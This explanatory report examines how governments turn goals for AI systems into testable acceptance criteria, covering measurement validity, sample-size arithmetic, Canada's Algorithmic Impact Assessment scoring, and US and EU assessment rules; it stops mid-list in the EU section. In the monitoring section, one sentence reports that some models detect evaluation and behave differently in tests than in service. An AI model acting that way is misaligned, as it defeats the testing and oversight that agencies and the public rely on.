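# Turning public goals into testable criteria for government AI systems

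## What it takes to make a public goal testable

Government agencies use AI systems to draft letters, answer questions from the public, sort applications and help officials decide who receives what. An agency that proposes such a system usually justifies it in broad terms, saying that it will be fair, give accurate answers and save staff time. These goals can't be tested until someone turns them into acceptance criteria. An acceptance criterion states a measure, a limit and a test that the system must pass before the agency uses it or keeps using it. Writing one requires choices, some technical and many legal or political, and the same system can pass or fail depending on those choices.

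### Public value

The broadest term for the goal is public value, which means what a public service should achieve for people, including fair treatment and lawful process as well as output. Mark Moore of Harvard's Kennedy School coined the term in a 1995 book, according to the New Zealand Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Understanding Public Value* (2017). Moore begins by comparing public services with business. A company's customers spend their own money, so they are the judges of what they get. People who receive a public service often don't pay its full cost. Taxpayers do, but they can express what they want only through politics, which conveys it imperfectly.

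*Creating Public Value* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible aims by two distinctions, welfare against justice and individual against collective. For a benefits office, relieving one applicant's hardship quickly is individual welfare, and paying that applicant what the law grants is individual justice. Reducing poverty across the city is collective welfare, and treating different groups of applicants equally is collective justice. A tool that speeds up letters helps with individual welfare but may damage individual justice. *Creating Public Value* also separates outputs, the things an organisation does, such as sending letters, from outcomes, the changes in people's lives that justify doing them.

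Only some of these aims are negotiable. An office may decide to answer in ten days instead of five, but it cannot decide that one entitled applicant in twenty will go without, because the entitlement is set in law. People disagree about how an office should use the freedom it does have. According to Moore's "strategic triangle", a public manager should align a valuable end, the capacity to reach it, and legitimacy and support from those who authorise and fund the work. Critics find this too hopeful where opinion is sharply divided and organised interests are strong. Their objection also applies to acceptance criteria, because a limit on errors settles a dispute only if the people with a stake in it accept whoever set the limit.

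### From the goal to the consequence of failure

Most of the qualities that agencies care about, such as fairness or service quality, are constructs, which people want to measure but cannot observe directly. An indicator is an observable quantity recorded as evidence about a construct. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow from political science a method for measuring constructs. An evaluator starts with a broad idea and all its possible meanings, narrows it to an explicit definition with named indicators, builds instruments to record them (such as scoring rules or guidelines for human judges), and only then takes measurements. *Position* argues that developers of AI tests often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. The choice of meaning is then buried in a scoring script, where an applicant or a lawyer is unlikely to find it. If the definition is written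 out separately, people who cannot read code can still debate it.

To decide whether a system goes live, an agency needs a measurement, something to compare the result with, a limit, and a rule for what happens next.

| Step | What someone has to settle | Who is best placed to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the service is for and what the law requires | Legislators and ministers, with legal advisers |
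| Construct | Which quality matters, defined in words | Policy and legal staff, caseworkers, applicants |
| Indicator | What to record as evidence, and who judges it | Test engineers and data scientists, checked by those who wrote the definition |
| Comparator | Better or worse than what | Service managers and evaluators |
| Limit | How much error is tolerable | The senior official answerable for the service |
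| Test sample | Which cases, how many, drawn how | Statisticians and test engineers |
| Consequence | What happens after a failure | The senior official or a governance board |

Government guidance covers parts of this process. In the British civil service's shared testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, teams write down target values, such as a maximum error rate, at the planning stage, and senior responsible owners and governance boards make the go/no-go decision. *Statement 27* of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to test performance against metrics defined in advance and to have a human check the test design. Methods for the whole process are still new. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out four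 stages for building a test from an organisation's own objectives. It was open for comment until October 2026.

Setting the limit is the step most easily left to the wrong person. A data scientist can report that a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, but someone who answers to the public should decide whether 5% is acceptable, because that depends on who bears the errors and what they lose.

### Construct validity

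A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the quality it is supposed to capture. It is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses both, and cites a New York City teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching skill doesn't change that much in a year, so the model was measuring something else.

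Jacobs and Wallach's benefits example comes from Universal Credit, the main British payment for people on low incomes. The system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived in a one-month window, which began when the person claimed. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would receive less as a result. The payment records were correct, but the system wrongly assumed that wages received in a month are the same as a monthly wage. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a simple test, moving the start of the window to see whether the answer changes, would have exposed the error.

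A proxy is an indicator that people use in place of the goal. US health programmes wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care, but several used models that predicted the cost of care. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients with better access. Researchers examined one of these cost models and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

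Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for validity. The results should look plausible (face validity), and the measure should cover everything relevant (content validity). The results should agree with other trusted measures of the same thing (convergent validity) without following something unrelated (discriminant validity). They should also predict related facts (predictive validity) and match what is already known about the construct (hypothesis validity). Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the results. For example, teacher scores led some schools to teach to the test, a case of what economists call Goodhart's law. On this account, validity is always a matter of degree, so an agency has to decide how much evidence is enough, and Wallach and colleagues would ask for more where the stakes are higher. Some constructs also have several legitimate meanings.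 Fairness is the main example in *Measurement and Fairness*, which contends that disputes over rival formulas are mostly about values.

A supplier's published test scores are a poor substitute for this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Such an exam uses easy numbers, so a high score is poor evidence that a candidate can do sums with awkward ones. Similarly, a high score on tidy general-knowledge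 questions is poor evidence that a system can handle letters from worried applicants.

### An invented example: "accurate" replies to benefit applicants

Suppose a benefits office wants a tool that reads letters from applicants and drafts replies, which a caseworker checks and sends. The supplier promises 95% accuracy. The office's public goal is for applicants to learn correctly what they are entitled to and what they must do. Accuracy is the construct being measured, but the 95% figure has no clear meaning until someone defines what counts as an error, which questions the figure covers and who judges the replies.

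An accuracy score depends on what counts as an error. If 10 of the 200 drafts in a trial misstate a rule, the tool scores 95%. If another 24 state every rule correctly but leave out the deadline for an appeal, counting those as errors lowers the score to 83%. The score also depends on whether accuracy is measured per statement or per reply. If a typical reply contains eight factual statements and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about 66% of replies (0.95^8) are right throughout. A supplier could therefore truthfully report 95% accuracy for a tool that makes a mistake in about a third of its letters.

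A testable goal also has to specify the population, because the overall score can be high even when the tool does badly for one group. Suppose 80% of letters are routine, such as a change of address or a request for a form, and the tool answers 99% of them correctly. The other 20% concern overpayments and disputed decisions, and it answers 79% of those correctly. The overall figure is again 95%, but applicants with the most money at risk get a wrong answer about one time in five. If the office cares about these applicants, it has to sample their letters separately and set a minimum score for them that the tool must meet regardless of its other results.

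The judge could be a caseworker, who knows the rules, or a former applicant, who knows whether the letter makes sense. A second AI model is cheaper than either. Wallach and colleagues recommend written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot to find where judges disagree. Any judge can make two kinds of error, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, calls random and systematic. Random error makes scores inconsistent, while systematic error pushes them all in one direction. Averaging over more letters reduces only random error. If the standard is 95% accuracy, a judge who overlooks one mistake in five will pass a tool that is 94% accurate, because its 6% error rate will look like 4.8%.

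The tool's letters should be compared with those caseworkers write without it. A tool that gets 95% of replies right is an improvement if caseworkers make mistakes in 8% of their own, but a step back if they make mistakes in 2%. The British *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises evaluators to document precisely how the work is done before the AI is introduced. Evaluators can't measure the old way of working once the AI has replaced it.

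### How many letters to check

If the office wants good evidence that at least 95% of the tool's draft letters are free of error, it can check a random sample and allow no errors. If the tool's true accuracy were exactly 95%, the chance that *n* random drafts were all correct would be 0.95 to the power *n*. That chance is 0.051 for 58 drafts and 0.0485, just under 0.05, for 59. It would be even smaller for a less accurate tool. So if 59 random drafts contain no error, the office can say with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 95%. Quality Digest, a trade publication for quality managers, gives the general formula as *n* = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence and R the accuracy to be shown. Raising R to 99% at the same confidence raises the sample to 299.

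The rule is strict even for good tools. A tool that is 97% accurate has only a 17% chance of producing 59 drafts without an error. An office can allow some errors if it checks more drafts. Finding at most one error in 93 drafts, or at most two in 124, supports the same claim. The office must also limit retries. A tool that is exactly 95% accurate passes the 59-draft test about once in twenty attempts, but a supplier allowed ten attempts, each with a fresh sample, has a 39% chance of passing at least once.

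A single percentage from a sample doesn't show how far it could be from the true figure. The usual way to show this is a confidence interval, a range calculated from the sample that allows for chance in which cases were drawn. If the office repeated the sampling many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true figure. With 95 correct drafts out of 100, the interval runs from about 89% to 98%, and with 950 out of 1,000 it narrows to between about 93.5% and just over 96%.

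This arithmetic assumes that the letters are a random sample of the population the office cares about. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The office needs the second, which has a wider interval because it has to allow for which questions happened to be in the set. Language models can also give different answers to the same letter, so *Statement 26* of the Australian standard warns that a single run of a test case may not be enough to decide whether the system passed.

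The office can now turn the supplier's promise into a criterion. It randomly selects 124 letters from all the letters about overpayments it received in the past year, excluding any the supplier has seen. Two caseworkers check the drafts for errors without knowing whether a colleague or the tool wrote each one. An error is any false statement about entitlement, amount or deadline, or any missing appeal right, and a third caseworker settles disagreements. If more than two of the tool's drafts contain an error, the office does not use the tool for overpayment letters, and the supplier may retest once, after a documented change. Reasonable people could disagree about every number in this criterion, but they would have a shared test to discuss.

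### Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

Passing such a test is evidence of how one version of the tool handles last year's letters. For a tool that answers one letter at a time, old letters are a fair stand-in for new ones. For a chatbot, conversations with an older system are a much weaker stand-in, as Wallach and colleagues explain, because what a person types next depends on what the system has just answered. Developers sometimes simulate users instead, but must then show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

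*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to keep measuring after launch: to confirm that the system works reliably in real conditions, to catch unforeseen outputs and drift, and to find unexpected consequences of using it in a new setting. It also reports that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in service.

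The system may also change after the office has tested it. The British framework calls for a retest whenever the data, the model or the surrounding software changes. According to *Evaluate*, the part of the Australian standard on formal testing, a system that learns as it runs needs closer monitoring because its behaviour can change without a new version to trigger a test.

For the benefits office, monitoring can mean drawing a random sample of letters every month and judging both the tool's draft and the reply the caseworker sent. The reply shows what the applicant received, and comparing it with the draft shows whether caseworkers are still catching the tool's mistakes. Complaints are a poor substitute for the sample, because an applicant who reads in an official letter that no appeal is possible will probably believe it and so not complain.

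## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: how the score works and what it requires

Governments can't examine every piece of software closely, so they need a way to decide which systems deserve the most attention. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). A department that wants to automate a decision completes it before launch and updates its answers later. The resulting score puts the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring more obligations.

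The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since April 2019, requires departments to complete the AIA. The Treasury Board is a cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments, and the Secretariat, its staff, maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance. The directive covers automated decision systems, Canada's term for technology that makes, or helps officials make, an administrative decision about someone. It aims to reduce risks to clients, institutions and society, and to make decisions more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable. The AIA score deals almost entirely with the first aim, reducing risks.

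### Which systems need an assessment

An administrative decision is one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a benefit, admitting a visitor to the country or hiring someone into the public service. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive extends beyond AI to hand-written rules that stand in for an official's judgement. Leaving the final decision to an official doesn't exempt a system, so a program that only summarises an applicant's file for the deciding officer needs an AIA. A chatbot that directs visitors to government web pages doesn't need one, however advanced it is, and neither does a program that rejects applicants under 18 where a regulation plainly sets that age. The letter-drafting tool in the invented benefits office would probably need an AIA if caseworkers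 used it for disputed decisions, but not if it only answered requests for forms.

The directive applies to about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes, is exempt because of the law that governs it. National security systems are also exempt, although the government wants departments to comply as far as secrecy allows. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department significantly changes them. Research and testing are exempt until the results affect real clients, which can happen in a pilot.

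### From answers to a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guidance, describes the scoring as of October 2025. A team should answer the questions at the start of the design phase, when the results can still shape the project, and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers match the system the developers built. The department publishes the second set of answers on the government's Open Government Portal. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, in six areas.

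| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged client groups, need for new legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | What it can do, who developed it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, learns in use or uses protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
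| Impact | Effects on rights, health, privacy and finances; how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, steps against bias | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to manage these risks, for a mitigation score of up to 75 points. Four of them, worth up to 10 points, are about consultation. The other 37, worth up to 65, are about data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails, reasons for decisions and a way to challenge them.

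If the department earns less than 80% of that maximum (fewer than 60 points), its risk score doesn't change. If it earns 60 or more, it deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage, gives the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. The guidance doesn't specify the denominator, but it must be the maximum risk score of 169, because only that puts the riskiest possible project at 100%, the top of the scale.

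A system with 90 of 169 risk points scores 53%, which places it at Level III. If it has 60 mitigation points, the department deducts 15% of the risk points, leaving 76.5, or 45%, which lowers the system to Level II. With 59 mitigation points, the department deducts nothing and the system stays at Level III.

This department's risk score falls by 13.5 points once it reaches 60 mitigation points. A lower mitigation score brings no reduction, and additional points don't increase it. A department with 40 points therefore has little scoring incentive to add a safeguard unless it can gain at least 20 points in total.

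The deduction lowers a system's level only if its score is a little above a boundary. If scores round to the nearest whole percentage, a system drops from Level II to Level I when its risk score is between 44 and 50, from III to II between 86 and 100, and from IV to III between 128 and 150. The ranges widen because the deduction is 15% of the score. The same safeguards take 7.5 points off a score of 50 and 22.5 off a score of 150, so the riskiest projects gain most. The guidance gives no rounding rule, so a system with 85 points, or 50.3%, could arguably be Level II or Level III.

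Adding up the areas also allows a low score in one to offset a high score in another. A system that scored all 52 points for impact and all 8 for the type of decision, but none elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and fall in Level II, the level for moderate impact. A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly score points for its data and its clients too, but no scoring rule raises a system's level because of its effects on rights or health alone. The mitigation score works the same way. A department that consulted nobody could earn 65 of the 75 points from its other safeguards and qualify for the deduction.

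These totals apply to one version of the questionnaire. An earlier edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The threshold for the deduction also changes with the maximum mitigation score. If the maximum were 77 points, for instance, a department would need 62 to get the deduction. Anyone checking a published score therefore needs to know which version the department used.

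### When nobody knows the answer

Under the guidance, a team that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but not for risk questions, where an unknown risk is scored as if it were absent.

A few points can change a system's level. Suppose a system would score 45, or 27%, if the team could answer every question. That score puts it in Level II. If the team can't answer questions that would have added three of those points, the score is 42, or 25%, and the system is in Level I. Level I doesn't require peer review, so no outside expert has to look at the answers behind the lower score.

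The second assessment, just before launch, should catch many of these cases because the team knows more by then. Under the guidance, departments should also have documentary evidence ready in case someone asks for it. Scoring an unknown risk at its highest value until the team finds the answer would give departments a better reason to find it. However, many early projects would then start at a higher level than they should.

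A team could also, in principle, try several sets of answers to get a better score and publish only the last. In version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the answers stayed on the user's own computer, and the user could save and reload them. This is the same problem as a supplier retaking an accuracy test until it passes, except that nobody outside the department would know how many attempts the team had made.

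### What each level requires

The table gives the main differences between levels in the 2023 text of the directive. A fourth review, which began in 2024, has since led to changes, but peer review and human involvement still increase with the level in the October 2025 guidance.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible, short-term | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Irreversible, perpetual |
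| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
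| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

In the worked example, a department with 59 mitigation points needs its deputy head, the senior official who runs it, to approve the system and a human to make the final decision. A sixtieth point removes both requirements. The safeguards that earned that point may be good, but it's hard to believe that one more of them makes a human decision-maker unnecessary.

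The level also affects how a department explains results to clients. At the lowest level, it can publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must give an explanation to each client it denies a benefit or service. Meeting a level's requirements doesn't lower the level. A department can change the level only by completing a new AIA with updated information.

### Tests without a pass mark

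Some duties apply at every level. Before launch, a department must develop processes to test its data and model for unintended bias and other factors that may unfairly affect outcomes. It must monitor outcomes on a schedule, check that its data are relevant, accurate and up to date, and tell clients how they can challenge a decision. If a supplier owns the software, the government must keep the right to access and test it for an audit or investigation. The department must also publish information on how effectively and efficiently the system meets the programme's objectives.

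For these duties, the directive sets no minimum accuracy, maximum gap between groups or number of cases to test. A department that found its system wrongly refusing one group twice as often as another would have to decide for itself, with its lawyers, whether that was bad enough to stop using it. The consequences of breaking the directive are also open-ended, since the Treasury Board can choose any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows.

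No impact score rules out deployment by itself. Even a Level IV system can go live if the Treasury Board approves it, at least two experts review it, a human makes the final decisions and the department meets the other requirements. The AIA therefore determines how much scrutiny a system gets, and a department that wants an acceptance criterion has to write its own.

The questionnaire gives departments a place to start, because it asks about expected benefits and performance against targets. One published example is a model used in Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. It identifies claims for which a recalculation would not change the benefit, so that officers needn't spend time on them. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this system, "officers can allocate their attention more effectively to critical tasks",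 which should improve service. That is a reasonable hope, but as worded nobody could show that it had failed, because it specifies no amount of time and no measure of service.

The same document mentions a safeguard that would make a much better test. Agents review a random sample of the claims for which the model predicts no change. Each mistake they find means a claimant's benefit should have changed, so the share of mistakes directly measures the harm the model could do. As with the benefits letters, 299 random checks without a mistake would be good evidence that the model was right about at least 99% of such claims. If the model set aside 100,000 claims, 99% accuracy could still leave up to 1,000 people with the wrong amount.

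### Peer review

At Level II and above, an outside expert must review the system before launch, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. The 2023 text lets a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience, and the guide strongly recommends using several reviewers at every level so that the review covers ethical as well as technical questions.

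The reviewer first checks the department's AIA answers against the evidence to confirm the impact level. If they don't match, the review should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy, because the other requirements depend on the level. The reviewer then examines data quality, fairness, privacy, security and how developers built the model. Reviewers should see the model where possible, but they don't have to reproduce the department's results. If the department reports 95% accuracy, for example, the reviewer can question how it arrived at the figure without rerunning the test.

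The department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest, along with institutional ties and earlier involvement in the project. It advises departments to look for reviewers outside their own staff and to be wary of two departments reviewing each other. The department can reject the reviewer's recommendations if it gives its reasons. If it publishes only a summary of the review, the department writes that summary in consultation with the reviewer.

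Peer review is still the strongest check in the process, because it is the only step that requires someone outside the department to compare the department's answers with the system. It would be stronger if reviewers had to rerun at least one of the department's tests on data they chose.

### How many systems have an assessment

In November 2025 the government published its first federal AI Register, which lists 409 systems at 42 institutions. There seems to be no official count of how many have an AIA. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read the whole register and found few signs of completed assessments. They also cite the TAG Register, a separate list of automated government tools kept at Western University in Ontario. It listed a public assessment for only 4% of 303 tools, or about 12.

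Neither number is a compliance rate. About 44% of the 409 systems were still in development and might not yet need a published AIA. Another 39% (about 160) were in production, but many of them do work such as translation or document search, which usually involves no administrative decision. None of the register fields that *Bureaucratic Silences* describes records whether the directive applies to a system or whether an AIA exists, so a reader can't tell a missing assessment from an unnecessary one. Adding a column that states whether the directive applies and links to the assessment would fix this.

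The researchers examined how the register presents government AI, especially what it leaves out. They counted features such as the intended users, the developer and the stage of development. They then sorted the descriptions using a framework for public-sector algorithms that covers the algorithm itself, the bureaucratic process around it, and the discretion left to officials. One author did the initial coding and discussed it with the others. They did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so their counts are firmer evidence than their interpretations.

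About 86% of the systems are for government employees to use. Just over a fifth use personal information, and nearly a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses. The entries focus on technical capabilities and efficiency, with little about how staff learn to use a system, when they may overrule it or how often it is wrong. Entries for pilots tend to acknowledge uncertainty, but those for systems already in use often mention only accuracy or speed. One system checks identity documents for Social Insurance Numbers, which Canadians need for work and benefits. It does so "when certain criteria are met", but its entry doesn't name the criteria.

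A tool that only officials use can have large effects on other people, so the 86% figure is not a sign of low risk. Officers at the Canada Border Services Agency use a search tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the register about how officers interpret the flags, so an outsider can't know whether a flag is a hint or triggers a search automatically.

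The study supports the conclusion that the public can't use the register to check whether a system meets its goal. An agency with a short entry may still have a training manual and a test report with error rates that it hasn't published. The entry for a tool called ProteBee is easier to check than most because it sets a target of cutting analysis time by at least 50%, although that target covers only speed.

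### The visa triage system

Canada's immigration department has one tool with a published AIA and peer review, but another, Chinook, is missing from the AI register, at least under its usual name. Officers have used Chinook since 2018 to view condensed versions of visa applications. Lawyers complained that the refusals it helped produce were generic and seemed to ignore applicants' evidence. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), the department replied that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, isn't AI and makes no decisions. That might explain its absence from the register, but it wouldn't exempt Chinook from the directive, which covers summaries prepared for deciding officers whether or not they involve AI. Chinook might be exempt because it predates April 2020, in which case the directive would apply only if the department had significantly changed it after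 that date.

The second tool sorts temporary resident (visitor) visa applications from abroad by complexity. It can also find applicants eligible in straightforward cases, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer still screens each application for admissibility and makes the final decision. Officers don't see the sorting rules or the system's analysis, so that neither influences them. The department requires an officer's decision even though the system's AIA score placed it at Level II, where the directive allowed fully automated decisions.

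The National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, carried out the peer review. The reviewers praised the model, a decision tree that sorts cases through a sequence of simple questions, for being easy to follow. They looked at how the developers had handled the shortage of refusals in the training data, and supported retraining the model every three months. They also recommended trying more complex kinds of model, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. This is a good example of how peer review can let the public see that a department had an alternative and why it turned it down.

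The AIA provides limited information about the system. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, and most of the others are closed, often yes or no. The department reports that it has processes for testing bias and correcting poor data, but much of the documentation isn't public. Das and colleagues found little about which facts the model uses, how it defines complexity or how sorting changes what happens to an application. The assessment covers bias by gender but doesn't substantially address nationality or wealth. It rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as little to none, on the grounds that the system only sorts applications and makes positive findings.

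To compare this account with applicants' experience, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration in September 2025. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the three that dealt specifically with temporary resident visas, which made up about 5% of the posts. Many writers were trying to work out the rules from other people's results. One described a friend who declared C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours and received a refusal citing insufficient finances. Others compared waiting times, including one who wrote that the official estimate had risen from around 210 days to over 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would count against them later.

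*Is This Not Enough?* describes three gaps between the official account and applicants' experiences. The department and its reviewers can follow the model's logic, but applicants can't. The official documents present one set of rules for everyone, while applicants believe that nationality and place of application affect their chances. The AIA also treats the effects as moderate and reversible, although a visa that arrives too late for a wedding or a birth is of little use.

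The posts can't show that the triage system caused any of this. Officers make the refusals, and applicants can't know how the system sorted their files. People who post on Reddit also aren't a random sample of applicants, since those with a refusal or a long wait have more reason to write. The evidence is better on the treatment of waiting time. Sorting applications changes the order and speed at which officers handle them, so delay is the most likely effect of a triage system. Delay isn't a question of rights in the narrow sense that the AIA considers. If simple applications move faster, complex ones may wait as long as before, or longer if officers' time goes elsewhere. The department could check this by comparing waiting times before and after the launch, separately for each level of complexity and each nationality. It could then set an acceptance criterion for how much longer the slowest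 group may wait.

### The government's case and the fourth review

The Secretariat's main argument for the AIA is that requirements should rise with a system's likely impact, because uniform rules would burden harmless systems if strict and let dangerous ones through if lenient. The questionnaire also makes departments consider appeals, data and privacy while the design can still change. When the government amended the directive after its third review, it said in *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that the changes would reinforce transparency and accountability, protect against harm and ensure fairness. Publishing the results at least lets outsiders criticise them, and the visa researchers would have had much less to study without a published AIA.

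The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* criticized the government's own directive for leaving out decisions about federal employees and ignoring bias arising from the model itself. The directive now covers employees, and its 2023 text requires tests of the model as well as the data. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) describes repeated changes to the AIA's questions and scoring, and reports that the officials in charge call it a work in progress.

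Critics have a good answer to the argument from transparency, which is that a ticked box saying a department has tested for bias doesn't tell the public what the test found. Das and colleagues point out that nobody outside the department can verify such claims. Proportionality has a weakness too, because it works only if the impact level is right, and the department's own answers determine that level.

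The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes several changes that address these problems. A senior official would have to approve each AIA. Before launch, the official would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive's requirements and is fair, effective and transparent. The Secretariat would publish an annual summary of these reports, which might finally show how many systems comply. Departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled the system, and use these records to correct faults. They would also have to test for accuracy, which the 2023 testing requirement doesn't mention.

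At least some of the proposed changes are now in force. The October 2025 guidance requires departments to approve their AIAs as well as review and update them, and it refers to a second reporting requirement, 6.5.2, that was not in the 2023 text. Both match the proposals. Other subsections have new numbers, so there were further additions, but the guidance doesn't show whether these include the accuracy test and the record of complaints. The proposed accuracy test sets no limit on errors, so a department could satisfy it by measuring a high error rate and launching the system anyway.

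## Impact assessments in the United States, the European Union, the Netherlands and Australia

The United States, the European Union, the Netherlands and Australia have assessments for AI systems before launch, but unlike Canada's questionnaire, none of them adds up points to determine how much scrutiny a system gets. The US rules list practices required for every high-impact system, and the EU prescribes what an assessment must describe. Dutch agencies bring together a team to debate a set of questions, while Australian agencies rate each risk separately. In all four, it is mostly up to the agency to decide how much error is acceptable.

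### United States: minimum practices

Federal agencies in the United States follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Russell Vought signed it on 3 April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. It replaced memorandum M-24-10 and is meant both to speed up the use of AI and to control its risks.

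The strictest rules apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects such things as people's rights, safety or access to government services. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, risk assessments of immigrants, and decisions on benefit claims. An agency can rebut the presumption by submitting a written explanation to its own chief AI officer.

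Whether a tool is high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". If the invented benefits office were a federal agency, a tool that recommended whether to grant a claim would almost certainly be high-impact. A tool that drafted the letter after a caseworker had decided might not be, although an applicant could lose the benefit if the letter gave the wrong appeal deadline. The memorandum also excludes software that follows only human-written rules, whereas Canada's directive covers such software. The US rules would therefore not cover the British Universal Credit calculation that counted two monthly wages as one month's income, however many people it harmed.

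Vought sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and give users and the public a way to comment, though both duties apply only where "appropriate".

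Tests should reflect the results the agency expects in real use. An agency without access to the model can send it questions and examine the answers, or it can give test data to the supplier and receive the results. The second method is much weaker, because the supplier evaluates its own system and has seen the questions. The memorandum encourages agencies to check that suppliers don't train their systems on the test data, a check that is harder once the supplier has a copy.

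The impact assessment must explain the system's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the existing process, using either metrics or qualitative analysis. It also covers the data, the costs, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign the document, but may proceed despite the reviewer's objections.

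Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place. The memorandum requires an agency to safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. This is the firmest consequence in any of the four designs, but it depends on whether the agency followed the practices. An agency that tests a system and finds errors in 20% of cases has still done the required testing. The agency must have a plan to stop using a system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but the memorandum gives no number for that level.

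Agencies can be excused from the practices in two ways. Pilots of limited size and length are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, and the people involved should be able to opt out where possible. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. But the same officer is responsible for promoting AI across the agency, and so has a reason to grant waivers readily.

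Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. They must also publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a use on the presumed list isn't high-impact. They don't have to publish their impact assessments or test results. The public can therefore count an agency's waivers but may be unable to learn how often its systems are wrong.

### European Union: the fundamental rights impact assessment

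Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk AI systems. This requirement applies mainly to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. High-risk systems include those that evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits.

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), who evaluated Dutch assessments for the country's interior ministry, list six things that Article 27 requires an organisation to describe:

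- the process in which it will use the system
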